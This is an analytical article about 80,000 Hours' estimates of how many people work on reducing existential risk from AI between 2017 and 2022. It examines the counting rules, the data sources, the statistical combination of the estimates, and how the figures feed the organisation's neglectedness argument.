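# 80,000 Hours' estimates of how many people work on AI existential risk

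## What was counted, and the first estimates up to August 2022

80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation that ranks the world's problems and points readers towards jobs on the ones it considers most pressing. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to help others the most with a given amount of time or money. For each problem it publishes a "problem profile", an article on how bad the problem is, how much effort already goes into it and what a newcomer could do about it. Its profile of artificial intelligence (AI) covers existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

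80,000 Hours has published several estimates of how many people work on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate was under 100 in 2017, about 300 in August 2022 and about 400 from December 2022. By 2026, the estimate in its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* was "a few thousand". All of these figures are rough and depend heavily on who counts as working on the problem.

### Why count people

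The interest in headcounts comes from the way 80,000 Hours compares problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more worker would do into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of present effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people, or how little money, the problem already has. The definitions look odd until one writes them as ratios, as *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the scheme, does for the same factors. Multiplied together, they cancel:

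good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The last ratio depends on the headcount, because adding one person to a problem is a 1% increase if 100 people already work on it and a 0.01% increase if 10,000 do.

The count matters because returns diminish. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals contribute less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which would mean that going from 100 workers to 200 produces as much progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more worker is then inversely proportional to the number already there, so a count that is a third of the true number makes the next recruit look three times as valuable as they are.

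The framework converts the count into a score. A problem with one full-time worker or none gets 12 points, and every tenfold increase subtracts two, so 100 workers give 8 points, 300 give about 7, and 1,000 give 6. 80,000 Hours adds that neglect is only a good sign if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. A field can also be empty because nothing useful can be done in it.

### The counting rules

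Benjamin Hilton wrote the 2022 version of the AI profile and made both of that year's estimates. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), which accompanied the revised figure of 400, states the counting rules most fully, but Hilton had already described most of them in September 2022 when defending the estimate of 300.

The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the labour of one full-time worker. For example, two researchers who each work 20 hours a week together count as one FTE (Stephen McAleese, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, 2022). The August 2022 profile said "people", though Hilton later referred to the same number as 300 FTE.

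Researchers, engineers and other staff count if they seem to work directly on technical AI safety (research and engineering meant to make AI systems safe) or on AI strategy and governance. The profile's note on method, as 80,000 Hours published it with the revision, then leaves out three groups:

- people who see themselves as on the way to such a job but are still building up their skills;
- machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use, where safety research isn't the main purpose of the system;
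- people whose work on AI ethics, or on AI safety in a wider sense, targets other harms and reduces existential risk only indirectly.

Under these rules, a doctoral student who is still learning the field is not counted, and neither is an engineer who trains a language model that a safety team later studies. Each full-time member of that team counts as one. The rules also exclude people who write about the problem and recruit for it. Hilton did not count the time spent writing the profile or anyone else's time at 80,000 Hours, but he accepted that people outside the count do a lot of relevant work.

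Operations staff were an open question in August. Hilton wasn't sure whether the people who run an AI safety organisation's office work on safety, but thought such ambiguities much smaller than the error in the data. They are not tiny. The 2017 version of the profile put the share of a research organisation's staff who do tasks other than research at around half, so a decision either way could change the total by something like a factor of two. (The December revision dealt with this by estimating "complementary roles" separately.)

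The third exclusion is the most contestable, since a good deal of ordinary computer science may turn out to help. But it follows from 80,000 Hours' framework, which normally counts only direct effort because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by usefulness. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research that isn't aimed at ageing. Indirect effort is supposed to be reflected in the solvability score instead, since doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches. That works if whoever scores solvability uses the same narrow definition of effort, but a reader who sees only the headcount will miss the correction.

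### Fewer than 100 people in 2017

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, an early announcement of an AI profile, measured neglect only by funding, which it put at "well under $10 million a year". In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

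Wiblin put global spending on the problem at $9 million for 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, and gave the field 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness. The note beside the score cites $10 million of annual funding. A staff of 100 would also have earned 8 points, so the funding and staffing measures agreed. As a rough check, $9 million spread over 100 people is $90,000 each, a believable cost for a researcher.

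Gavin Leech was still quoting the 2017 number in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), as one of the figures that had persuaded him to care about AI safety. 80,000 Hours may also have given an intermediate figure. A reader of co-founder Benjamin Todd's newsletter recalled that the organisation "used to say 200 people" in about 2021. Todd's reply neither confirmed nor corrected this, and a reader's memory is weak evidence for a published estimate.

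### The August 2022 estimate

The new profile came out at the end of August 2022. Its figure of around 300 is based on one source, AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice maintains. Hilton (2022) describes the method in a footnote to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Hilton went through the organisations in the database, estimated what proportion of each one's listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and added up the results. For example, a hypothetical organisation with 40 people listed, a quarter of whom seemed to qualify, would add 10 to the total. The process took three to four hours.

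About 200 of the 300 worked on technical safety research, and the rest worked on strategy research, policy research or advocacy.

Hilton acknowledged that much of this was judgement, such as deciding whether a given research agenda seems to be about AI safety in particular. Hilton also warned that the total would be too low if AI Watch lacked data on some organisations, and too high if it counted people twice or still listed people who had left the field. The 90% confidence interval ran from around 100 to around 1,500, meaning Hilton thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was in that range.

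The interval is wide and lopsided, from a third of the central estimate to five times it. The geometric mean of its endpoints, 100 and 1,500, is about 390, above the central estimate of 300, so Hilton evidently thought a large undercount more likely than an equally large overcount. On the framework's scale, the interval runs from 8 points down to about 5.6.

Some readers found 300 surprisingly low. One asked how it could be so small after AI had been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton pointed to the strict definition and to the size of the movement, which Hilton put at up to about 10,000 engaged people, with perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 of them focused on existential risk or the long-term future. Hilton called the 300 "10% of these people", but it is 3% of the larger group and 15 to 30% of the smaller. The comparison still makes 300 more believable if nearly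 everyone in the field comes from effective altruism, which Hilton thought was the case.

### What AI Watch contained

Rice started the database in October 2017 and writes on AI Watch that it has "no firm criteria for inclusion". Rice looks for people with some public output on AI safety, even just a few blog posts, and for names that keep coming up in discussions and workshop lists. At organisations that also do other work, Rice tries to add only the safety staff, but adds everyone if Rice can't tell them apart. The database also includes office managers. Start and end dates are often missing because they are hard to find.

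All of this raises the raw count. Leech reported a raw count of 778 people in 2020, including many false positives, and said the last big update was in 2018. If the list was no shorter by 2022, Hilton removed well over half of it by judging what proportion of people to count.

Contributors type AI Watch's entries in by hand from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and archived websites. Its code repository has queries to catch mistakes, such as two people with the same surname at one organisation, or one person with two open-ended positions there. These checks only compare entries within a single organisation. They would miss somebody listed at two organisations, or somebody who left years ago and whose only position has no end date. Both would inflate the total that Hilton added up organisation by organisation, unless the guess at each proportion allowed for them.

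Critics worried more about what the database left out. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had looked through it a few weeks earlier, called it "very bad" and listed missing researchers, including Mark Xu, John Wentworth and Quintin Pope. Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI also seemed to be missing entirely. The commenter found it strange that such prominent introductory material relied on the database.

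McAleese's count from the following month has 10 researchers at Conjecture, 10 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, 4 at Apart Research and 2 at the Alignment Research Center. By that count, adding these four missing organisations would have raised Hilton's total by 26 people, or less than a tenth. The omissions are embarrassing for a database of the field, but these four have little effect on the estimate.

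### Other people's guesses, 2020 to 2022

McAleese also collected earlier guesses from a 2020 Vox article, a 2021 presentation, a Twitter thread by Todd, a post on the forum LessWrong, and tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022). Most cover only technical work, so they should be compared with Hilton's estimate of about 200 technical researchers.

| Estimate | Date | Number | Who it covers |
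|---|---|---|---|
| Vox article | 2020 | about 50 | technical only |
| Presentation | 2021 | fewer than 100 | technical only |
| Todd's thread | 2022 | about 100 | researchers at about 10 AI safety groups |
| LessWrong post | 2022 | about 150 | technical only |
| tlevin | June 2022 | 100 to 200 | technical only |
| Hilton | August 2022 | about 300 | technical, strategy, policy and advocacy |
| McAleese | September 2022 | about 400 | about 300 technical, 100 non-technical |

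Some of these estimates are very rough. Todd multiplied about ten groups by about ten researchers each to get about 100, and said there had been about 30 in 2017.

The discussion under tlevin's post helps explain why the guesses differ. An earlier draft had said "under 1,000", which tlevin lowered after readers objected that it was far too high. Leech then called 100 to 200 a serious undercount, because Leech's own incomplete tally from two years earlier had reached 300. Others replied that the old tally was inflated. It counted 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research page listed 9, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which had 24 staff in total. Leech explained that the CHAI figure included PhD students and that the MIRI figure relied partly on what well-connected people had said. The tally also included strategy and policy staff,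 who made up about half the field by Leech's estimate, while tlevin's range excluded them.

Leech guessed that 600 people were currently working seriously on at least one alignment project (alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). Asked for full-time equivalents, Leech guessed 350, and didn't want anyone to treat that as authoritative. The two guesses, made in the same conversation, differ by a factor of 1.7 because they use different units.

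McAleese did the most careful of these counts, checking each organisation's staff pages, publication lists and LinkedIn, and asking people who worked there. The count was 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). Some entries still changed after readers objected. The number of non-technical researchers listed at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fell from 10 to 4, and one commenter argued that the non-technical total should be about 55.

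The largest row in McAleese's technical table is "Other", with 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and belonged to none of the listed organisations. They include independent researchers such as Wentworth, graduate students, and participants in training programmes, some of whom Hilton would have left out because they were still building their skills. Without that row, McAleese's technical total is 197, almost the same as Hilton's 200. Both counts are rough, so the match may be partly luck. But Hilton's method was most likely to miss people outside organisations, and AI Watch's description of its gaps lists individual researchers first.

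## The December 2022 revision from 300 to 400

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised the figure in its AI profile from 300 to around 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 worked on technical safety, and the rest on strategy, other governance research or advocacy. The August estimate had used a single database. For the revision, Hilton made three estimates of both technical and governance work and combined them.

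One estimate again came from AI Watch. For each organisation in it, Hilton checked how many staff were listed in total, how many were listed in 2022, and how many were researchers. The other two estimates adapted earlier work by Gavin Leech and Stephen McAleese to Hilton's counting rules. The intervals in the table below are Hilton's, while the totals, the shares and the last row are reconstructed from Hilton's means.

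| Input | Technical: mean (90% interval) | Governance: mean (90% interval) | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 | 56% |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 | 85% |
| McAleese, adjusted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 | 77% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

The AI Watch row shows how much the estimates depend on judgement. In August, Hilton had estimated about 200 technical and 100 governance workers from the same database. In December, the technical estimate hardly changed, but the governance estimate rose by half. So nearly half of the rise from 300 to 400 could have come from Hilton rereading the same list.

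### Leech's model

Leech built the two-part model in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* to argue that the usual headcounts leave out academics whose ordinary research helps with AI safety.

The smaller part covers people at organisations that work on AI safety deliberately. Leech estimated their number by starting with everyone in effective altruism and filtering by interest in AI risk, direct work and share of time spent on it. Leech also attempted a headcount and listed some overlapping sources for the size of the field, including AI Watch and the Alignment Forum. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Forum, and Leech knew of 37 who were full-time.

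The larger part covers academic computer scientists who work on AI, of whom Leech estimated there were 84,000 to 103,000. Leech multiplied that number by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
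- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning control of much more advanced systems.

Work on robustness shows why the categories overlap. If random noise in the input can reliably break a system, that is both a safety problem and a limit on what the system can do.

With the invented values C = 80%, S = 5%, CS = 5% and SL = 5%, the capabilities term is 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002, and the short-term safety term is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. SR is then 0.45%, and 0.45% of 90,000 academics is 405 people. SL multiplies both terms, so raising it from 5% to 10% doubles the estimate to 810. If short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, SL is close to zero and so is the academic contribution.

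Nobody has measured these shares. Leech said none of them was obvious and warned that "the output means are not to be trusted". Leech also assumed that academic work is 80% less effective than the same amount of deliberate safety work, which would reduce the 405 people in the example to the equivalent of 81.

The model is meant to include indirect work, which Hilton's rules exclude, so Hilton changed Leech's relevance shares to suit the narrower definition. Hilton also added a similar estimate for academics outside computer science. The pool has about 90,000 people, so each tenth of a percentage point adds 90 people to the total. This is probably why the interval for technical work is so wide here. Its upper end is 15 times its lower end, compared with 7 times for AI Watch and 5 times for McAleese.

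Leech's count of people at each organisation also had problems. In the discussion under their post, tlevin objected to the entries for MIRI and CHAI and to the figure of 34 people for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford whose AI safety group had 4 members. Zach Stein-Perlman, an intern at AI Impacts, added that Leech had counted 7 people there, when it had never had more than about 4.

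Leech replied that the numbers were out of date. Leech thought the count for the Future of Humanity Institute had included research scholars because their programme was expected to grow, which it didn't.

These errors affect the estimate less than the academic shares do. If Hilton carried over all of the disputed people at MIRI (31), CHAI (17) and the Future of Humanity Institute (30), and counted them as technical, Leech's technical figure would be 78 too high. Removing them would lower that figure from 580 to 502, and the combined technical figure from 312 to about 297.

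### McAleese's table of organisations

McAleese's count is much easier to check because *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives each organisation or research group its own row, with an estimate, lower and upper bounds, and McAleese's confidence rating. The totals, 277 technical and 86 non-technical, are the sums of the rows.

The largest technical entry is "Other" with 80 people, followed by CHAI (25) and the AI companies DeepMind (20), OpenAI (20) and Anthropic (15). Three rows cover the groups of the academics Sam Bowman (8), Jacob Steinhardt (8) and David Krueger (7). The non-technical entries include OpenAI, DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, with 10 people each. McAleese thought the non-technical total was less accurate because the work is harder to define and McAleese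 had put less effort into counting it.

Readers corrected the table over the following days. Mauricio, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that two organisations listed with 15 non-technical researchers between them seemed to have no full-time ones, and McAleese deleted both. McAleese also cut the figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 and the figure for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 5 to 3. The non-technical figure for OpenAI, however, rose from 5 to 10 after Stein-Perlman said it was too low.

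The estimate for CSET stayed at 10. Mauricio had heard on good authority that it had well under 10 researchers focused on safety, but McAleese found a core group of about 5, another 20 to 30 people around them, and more than 20 publications that year, perhaps half of them on AI governance. Both descriptions of the staff could be accurate if the two were counting different people.

McAleese lowered the technical estimates for MIRI from 15 to 10 and for CHAI from 30 to 25. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, noticed that the original Alignment Forum row counted some people twice, since four or five of the top authors that year were already listed under their employers. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months by hand and used the results to create the "Other" row.

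McAleese added two more university groups, with 5 people between them, in February 2023, so Hilton probably saw a technical total of 272. Hilton made minor changes to how McAleese had categorised the organisations and arrived at 267 technical and 81 governance workers.

McAleese's range for the technical total, 99 to 558, adds up the lower bounds for each organisation and then the upper bounds. The true total could be 99 only if every organisation were at its lower bound. The range is therefore too wide unless McAleese's errors mostly run in the same direction, and Hilton's adjusted interval of 110 to 552 is almost as wide. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) uses the rounded central figures, 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, as its 2022 baseline.

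### Combining the three estimates

Hilton combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267 is about 312. For governance, the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81 is about 107. The total is 419, of which 74% is technical. These recalculated figures match the published "around 400" and "three quarters".

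Ordinary averages would have given 458. The difference comes mostly from Leech's 580, which raises an ordinary average more than a geometric mean. Hilton's choice of the geometric mean makes sense for estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

Even so, the result depends heavily on Leech's model. Without it, the geometric means of the other two inputs are 229 technical and 111 governance workers, or about 340 in total, which is slightly less than AI Watch gives by itself. The increase over the AI Watch figure therefore came from Leech's model, whose academic shares were not measured, rather than from McAleese's table, the most carefully checked of the three inputs.

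The split between technical and governance work is less certain than the total. AI Watch and McAleese give almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but McAleese counts 71 more technical workers and 70 fewer governance workers. Across the three inputs, the technical share ranges from 56% to 85%. The published figure of three quarters is a fair middle value, but the sources don't agree on it.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as governance work. Hilton counted advocates as well as researchers. Mauricio wanted a lower number for the Future of Life Institute partly because it seemed to do more policy and field-building than research, so one count could include people the other left out. Locke_USA, who commented under tlevin's post and had more than three years of experience in policy work, used a much stricter definition, estimating that about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality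 AI policy work, excluding academic strategy research. Locke_USA would have been "highly skeptical" of any list of more than 75. If there were 25 governance workers and Hilton's 312 technical ones, the technical share would be 93%.

Smaller corrections make little difference. Replacing Hilton's non-technical total of 81 with Mauricio's 55 lowers the combined governance figure from 107 to 94 and the overall total from 419 to 406.

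### Is the interval of 200 to 1,000 right?

To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that the estimates were approximately lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Under this assumption, the true number is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. A lognormal quantity can't be negative and has a long upper tail, which suits a headcount that might have missed a lot of people. Hilton's inputs fit the assumption only loosely. For example, a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848 has a mean of about 670, but Hilton's mean is 580.

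Hilton's post gives no formula for combining the three inputs, but two reconstructions show what ranges they can support. The first takes the geometric mean of the three lower ends and of the three upper ends, which gives 101 to 818 people for technical work and about 45 to 265 for governance, or roughly 146 to 1,083 in total. This approach is right if the three inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, so that having three is no better than having one.

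The other reconstruction treats the inputs as independent, so some of their errors cancel out and the same addition gives a range of about 220 to 715. The published interval is wider than this but narrower than 146 to 1,083.

The inputs are not independent. Leech used AI Watch as a source for the field's size. AI Watch and McAleese both drew on team pages and LinkedIn, so a researcher whose employer doesn't list them is likely to be missing from both. Hilton also decided what counted as direct work in all three estimates, so a rule that was too strict or too loose would have shifted all three in the same direction. Shared mistakes like these don't cancel out, although Hilton expected the mistakes to roughly cancel, as they often do in a rough estimate with many steps.

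Todd's revised guess is close to Hilton's 312, but it also may not be an independent fourth source. In an October 2022 comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Todd replaced the earlier figure of 100 technical researchers with 300, and thought 300 more likely to be too high than too low. According to another commenter, the introduction to effective altruism in which Todd's figure appeared cites AI Watch among its sources.

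The wider reconstruction is therefore closer to the truth, and the published lower bound of 200 looks a little too high. But McAleese's bounds are too wide, which is a reason not to put much weight on this conclusion.

The interval narrowed a lot, from an upper end 15 times its lower end in August to 5 times in December. A second reading of AI Watch accounts for much of this, since adding up the ends of its two December intervals gives 127 to 895, where the upper end is 7 times the lower. Hilton also meant the interval to include uncertainty about the choice of definition, and doubted that more work could reduce that part.

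### Complementary roles

The revision also included a new estimate of about 800 people in complementary roles, meaning support jobs such as operations. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022 at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff across the whole field. The mean estimate was 770 full-time equivalents, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

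The lower end can't be right. According to McAleese, AI Impacts had two researchers and two support staff, so the lower end would mean that this one very small organisation employed all the support staff in the field.

The likely cause is Hilton's use of a normal distribution for the ratio. Suppose researchers make up 50% of staff on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (both numbers are invented). A normal distribution then gives nearly a 5% chance that researchers make up more than 100% of staff, which is impossible because it would require a negative number of support staff. A lower end of 2 thus reflects a poor choice of distribution and widely varying ratios, and there is no reason to think support staff might be that rare.

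The mean is also doubtful. It implies nearly two support workers for each direct worker, while the 2017 profile implied about one. Some people may also appear in both estimates, because an engineer or advocate whom AI Watch doesn't list as a researcher could count as a direct worker under Hilton's rules and still raise the estimate of support staff. 80,000 Hours described the 800 as highly uncertain, and it's best to leave it out of any total.

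### A better estimate, not a larger field

The change from 300 to 400 is unlikely to mean that the field grew by a third in four months. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* modelled the number of technical researchers as growing by about 28% a year. At that rate, a field of 300 would have gained about 25 people between the end of August and 19 December.

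In a note to the revised figure, Hilton likewise described the change as a "(hopefully!) improved estimate" and not a notable change in the number of researchers. The new estimate took about two days of work, compared with three to four hours for the old one. Hilton stopped there because the errors in the data would be hard to reduce and a better number seemed unlikely to change anyone's decision. On 80,000 Hours' scale for neglectedness, the difference between 300 and 400 people is a quarter of a point.

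## How the number was used to argue that the field is neglected

80,000 Hours put the headcount in the opening summary of its 2022 AI profile, as part of a case for working on AI risk. Hilton argued as follows:

1. The risk is large. Hilton guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years is around 10%, though some experts think it's as low as 0.5% and others put it well above 50%.
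2. Few people work on it. Hilton counted about 300, and put spending on reducing the worst risks at about $50 million in 2020, when spending on making AI more capable ran to billions.
3. Progress is possible. It looks hard, but the field is young and has many avenues for research, so Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable".

Hilton concluded that AI-related catastrophe may be the world's most pressing problem, and the best one to work on for people well placed to contribute.

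The second premise matters a lot because headcounts differ so much between problems. 80,000 Hours' scoring tables allow for differences of six orders of magnitude in neglectedness but only four in solvability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the realistic range for solvability at only two or three orders of magnitude. If that's right, a problem's rank depends more on how big and how neglected it is than on how easy it is to solve.

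The argument works only if its first two premises are about the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that using different definitions for scale and neglectedness will distort the result, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. Hilton's profile includes the danger that AI worsens geopolitical conflict, but Hilton's count excludes people who work on preventing conflict between great powers or on improving how institutions make decisions. Some of them presumably reduce part of the 10% risk, so the count covers a narrower problem than the risk estimate does.

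### The spending comparison

Hilton had no direct figure for spending on AI capabilities, and the best available number was DeepMind's 2020 expenses, about £1 billion. Hilton guessed that DeepMind accounted for 10% of all spending on capabilities, which gives £10 billion. Hilton used the AI sector's 2021 revenue, around $340 billion, as an upper bound. The resulting range was $1 billion to $340 billion a year.

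Hilton added that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing the risk. This is a mistake, because $1 billion is 20 times $50 million. The middle guess of £10 billion gives a ratio of roughly 250, and the upper bound gives 6,800, though revenue is a poor measure of research spending. The low end would mean that the whole world spent less than DeepMind alone, so the ratio is very likely above 20.

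However, 80,000 Hours' formula doesn't use the ratio. Only the $50 million spent on safety bears on neglectedness, because the value of one more safety researcher depends on how much safety work there already is. If capabilities spending doubled and safety spending stayed the same, the neglectedness score wouldn't change. Faster progress in AI might raise the risk or leave less time to reduce it, but that would be a reason to change the estimates of scale or solvability.

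### What one more person is worth

With N as the number of workers, logarithmic returns can be written as:

progress = k × ln N

One more person then adds about k/N, so going from 300 workers to 400 cuts the value of the next recruit by a quarter. The interval of 200 to 1,000 matters more. Compared with a true number of 400, the next recruit is worth twice as much if the number is 200 and only 40% as much if it is 1,000, a fivefold difference between the two ends.

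In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this pattern. He considers a field with many separate problems, which people solve from easiest to hardest. About as many problems take 1 to 10 units of work as take 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. If the harder problems are no more valuable on average, each tenfold increase in total work yields roughly the same benefit.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of work achieves a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. When people in the model worked on all the problems at once, a unit achieved about a quarter as much, so the logarithmic rule slightly underestimated the value of later work.

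The resources in this model are all the work done so far, whereas Hilton counted the people working now. This makes no difference if the field grows steadily, because the total past work is then a fixed multiple of the current staff's annual work. At McAleese's growth rate of 28% a year, that multiple is about four.

A bigger worry is that Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to break down near the beginning or end of a field, and Hilton described AI safety as very young. The rule also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. *Against neglectedness* objects that the approach doesn't apply where progress does little good until someone combines the results at the end. AI safety could be like that, if a safe system needs several parts that are useless without each other. The 1/N rule is a sensible default for a field nobody understands well, but there's no evidence that AI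 safety follows it.

The formula also assumes that k is positive. A reader called Sjlver questioned this in a comment on Hilton's August 2022 announcement, arguing that research on making models more robust or easier to understand could lead companies to deploy powerful systems sooner. Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' website director, replied that people who aim at a goal will usually move things towards it on average, but agreed that the difficulty of telling what works counts against a career in the field. Hilton found it hard to believe that a world with no safety work would be safer, but acknowledged that both sides were relying on intuition. If Sjlver is right about some kinds of work, k is negative for them, and a smaller headcount means that each person who joins does more harm.

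### Would a better count have changed decisions?

Hilton thought a more careful count wouldn't change anyone's decision, partly because 80,000 Hours would call the field highly neglected whether 300 or 400 people worked in it.

80,000 Hours' scoring rules support this more strongly than Hilton did. On its scale, $50 million of annual spending earns about 6.6 points, 300 people earn 7.05 and 400 earn 6.8. When the measures disagree, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest score, because that is where most of the resources are. So money would have set the score both before and after the revision, and the headcount would have had no effect until it passed 500. (The spending figure was two years old by then, so the real threshold was probably higher.)

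If a reader ignored money and went by headcount alone, learning that the true number is 1,000 and not 400 would make AI risk look 2.5 times less valuable to work on. That would change the reader's choice only if another problem was already within a factor of 2.5. An error of this size is small compared with the other differences 80,000 Hours describes. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* claims a gain of over 100 times from choosing the right problem. The organisation also thinks the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, and the risk estimates that Hilton cited differ by a factor of at least 100.

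So Hilton was right about most people's choice between problems. It could still matter when the choice is close, such as between AI and engineered pandemics.

A reader equally suited to technical and governance work would learn more from a better estimate of the split between them than from a better total. Hilton's combined estimates were 312 technical workers and 107 in governance. If both kinds of work are equally important and equally solvable, the next governance worker is 2.9 times as valuable as the next technical one under the 1/N rule. With the AI Watch figures the ratio is only 1.3, and with the figures adapted from Leech it is 5.8. More counting might not improve the estimate of the split, though, because the sources disagree partly about what governance work is.

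### How many people would be enough?

In January 2023 a reader named Sanjay pointed out that 80,000 Hours didn't say in the profile whether it wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. He thought readers should know whether the field was somewhat or extremely short of people. McAleese answered in October 2025, under the 80,000 Hours post on the revised figure, that "a few thousand" full-time workers seemed like the minimum, judging by similar problems in the past.

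The comparisons behind that answer included the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. McAleese acknowledged that the choice of comparison matters enormously, because Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone and the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people. A few thousand is a reasonable guess if AI safety resembles a large modern research project, but nobody knows whether it does.

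The guess also fits badly with the argument from neglect. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the field's size is worth the same, and there is no minimum size. If the field needs a few thousand people before it can succeed, one more person in a field of 400 might achieve very little alone, and the strongest reason to join would be to help the field reach that size.

Logarithmic returns can show whether one field is neglected relative to another. A commenter in *Is AI safety still neglected* reasoned that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, it should get ten times the resources. This follows if the two problems are equally solvable, because one more person then does equal good in either field when each has people in proportion to its size. By that standard, AI safety could have several times as many workers as another field and still be short of people.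 A headcount for one field can't show whether it is neglected in this sense, which is why another reader, aaron_mai, asked Hilton to add an estimate for at least one other cause.

### Academic and other indirect work

Leech had challenged the neglect argument two years before Hilton's profile, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, arguing that academics in neighbouring fields might contribute about as much as the people who work on AI safety deliberately. Leech's examples of this academic work included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. Leech still thought AI safety was probably a priority, because even the larger field was tiny compared with capabilities research and the importance of the problem.

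Buck, a commenter, gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people working on other things would rarely help with the core problems. Buck also noticed that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but considered two contributions from deliberate safety work in 2019 alone more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind.

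Buck guessed that deliberate safety work made up about 70% of the total, weighted by value. Under logarithmic returns, that would make one more direct worker worth 30% less than an estimate based on the headcount alone. If academics contribute as much as direct workers, as Leech thought possible, the reduction is 50%. The disagreement matters about as much as the change from 300 to 400, or somewhat more, but it doesn't overturn the argument that the field is neglected.

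The academic share could also be much smaller. Leech had discounted academic work by 80%. Another commenter, Vojta, wouldn't have been surprised if research done without the right motive was as little as 10% or as much as 98% less useful. At 98%, the academic contribution would be a tenth of Leech's estimate. The same kind of discount could apply to direct workers. One commenter in *Is AI safety still neglected* had talked to various researchers and thought that fewer than 50 people were doing promising work on existential safety.

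Todd replied more generally to Leech's post that nearly every problem benefits from work in neighbouring fields, so Leech's finding should lower AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more of this help than other problems do. Another commenter compared AI safety to animal welfare, which is still neglected even though a large academic field studies animals. Todd expected counting this help to make a bigger difference for causes that look very small, so AI safety might fall relative to climate change but perhaps not relative to global priorities research. Leech agreed that the ranking wouldn't change if every problem got equal help, but thought the absolute amount still mattered, because people planning a career in safety need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them.

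80,000 Hours' answer is to account for indirect work under solvability. Suppose outsiders contribute as much as direct workers. Doubling the direct effort then raises the total by only half, which solves about 58% as much of the problem as doubling everything would (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2), so the solvability estimate should be about 58% of what it would otherwise be. Hilton's summary describes solvability only in words, so a reader can't tell whether "moderately tractable" includes this correction.

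Such a correction cannot account for people who do direct work but are missing from the lists. An academic named Ben raised this problem about McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts staff at AI safety organisations. Ben knew from academia that some researchers focus on safety without belonging to such an organisation or describing their work that way. McAleese agreed that the method misses people outside these organisations. Hilton's rules would include such researchers, but searching a list of safety organisations is unlikely to find them.

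### Was it wise to publicise the figure?

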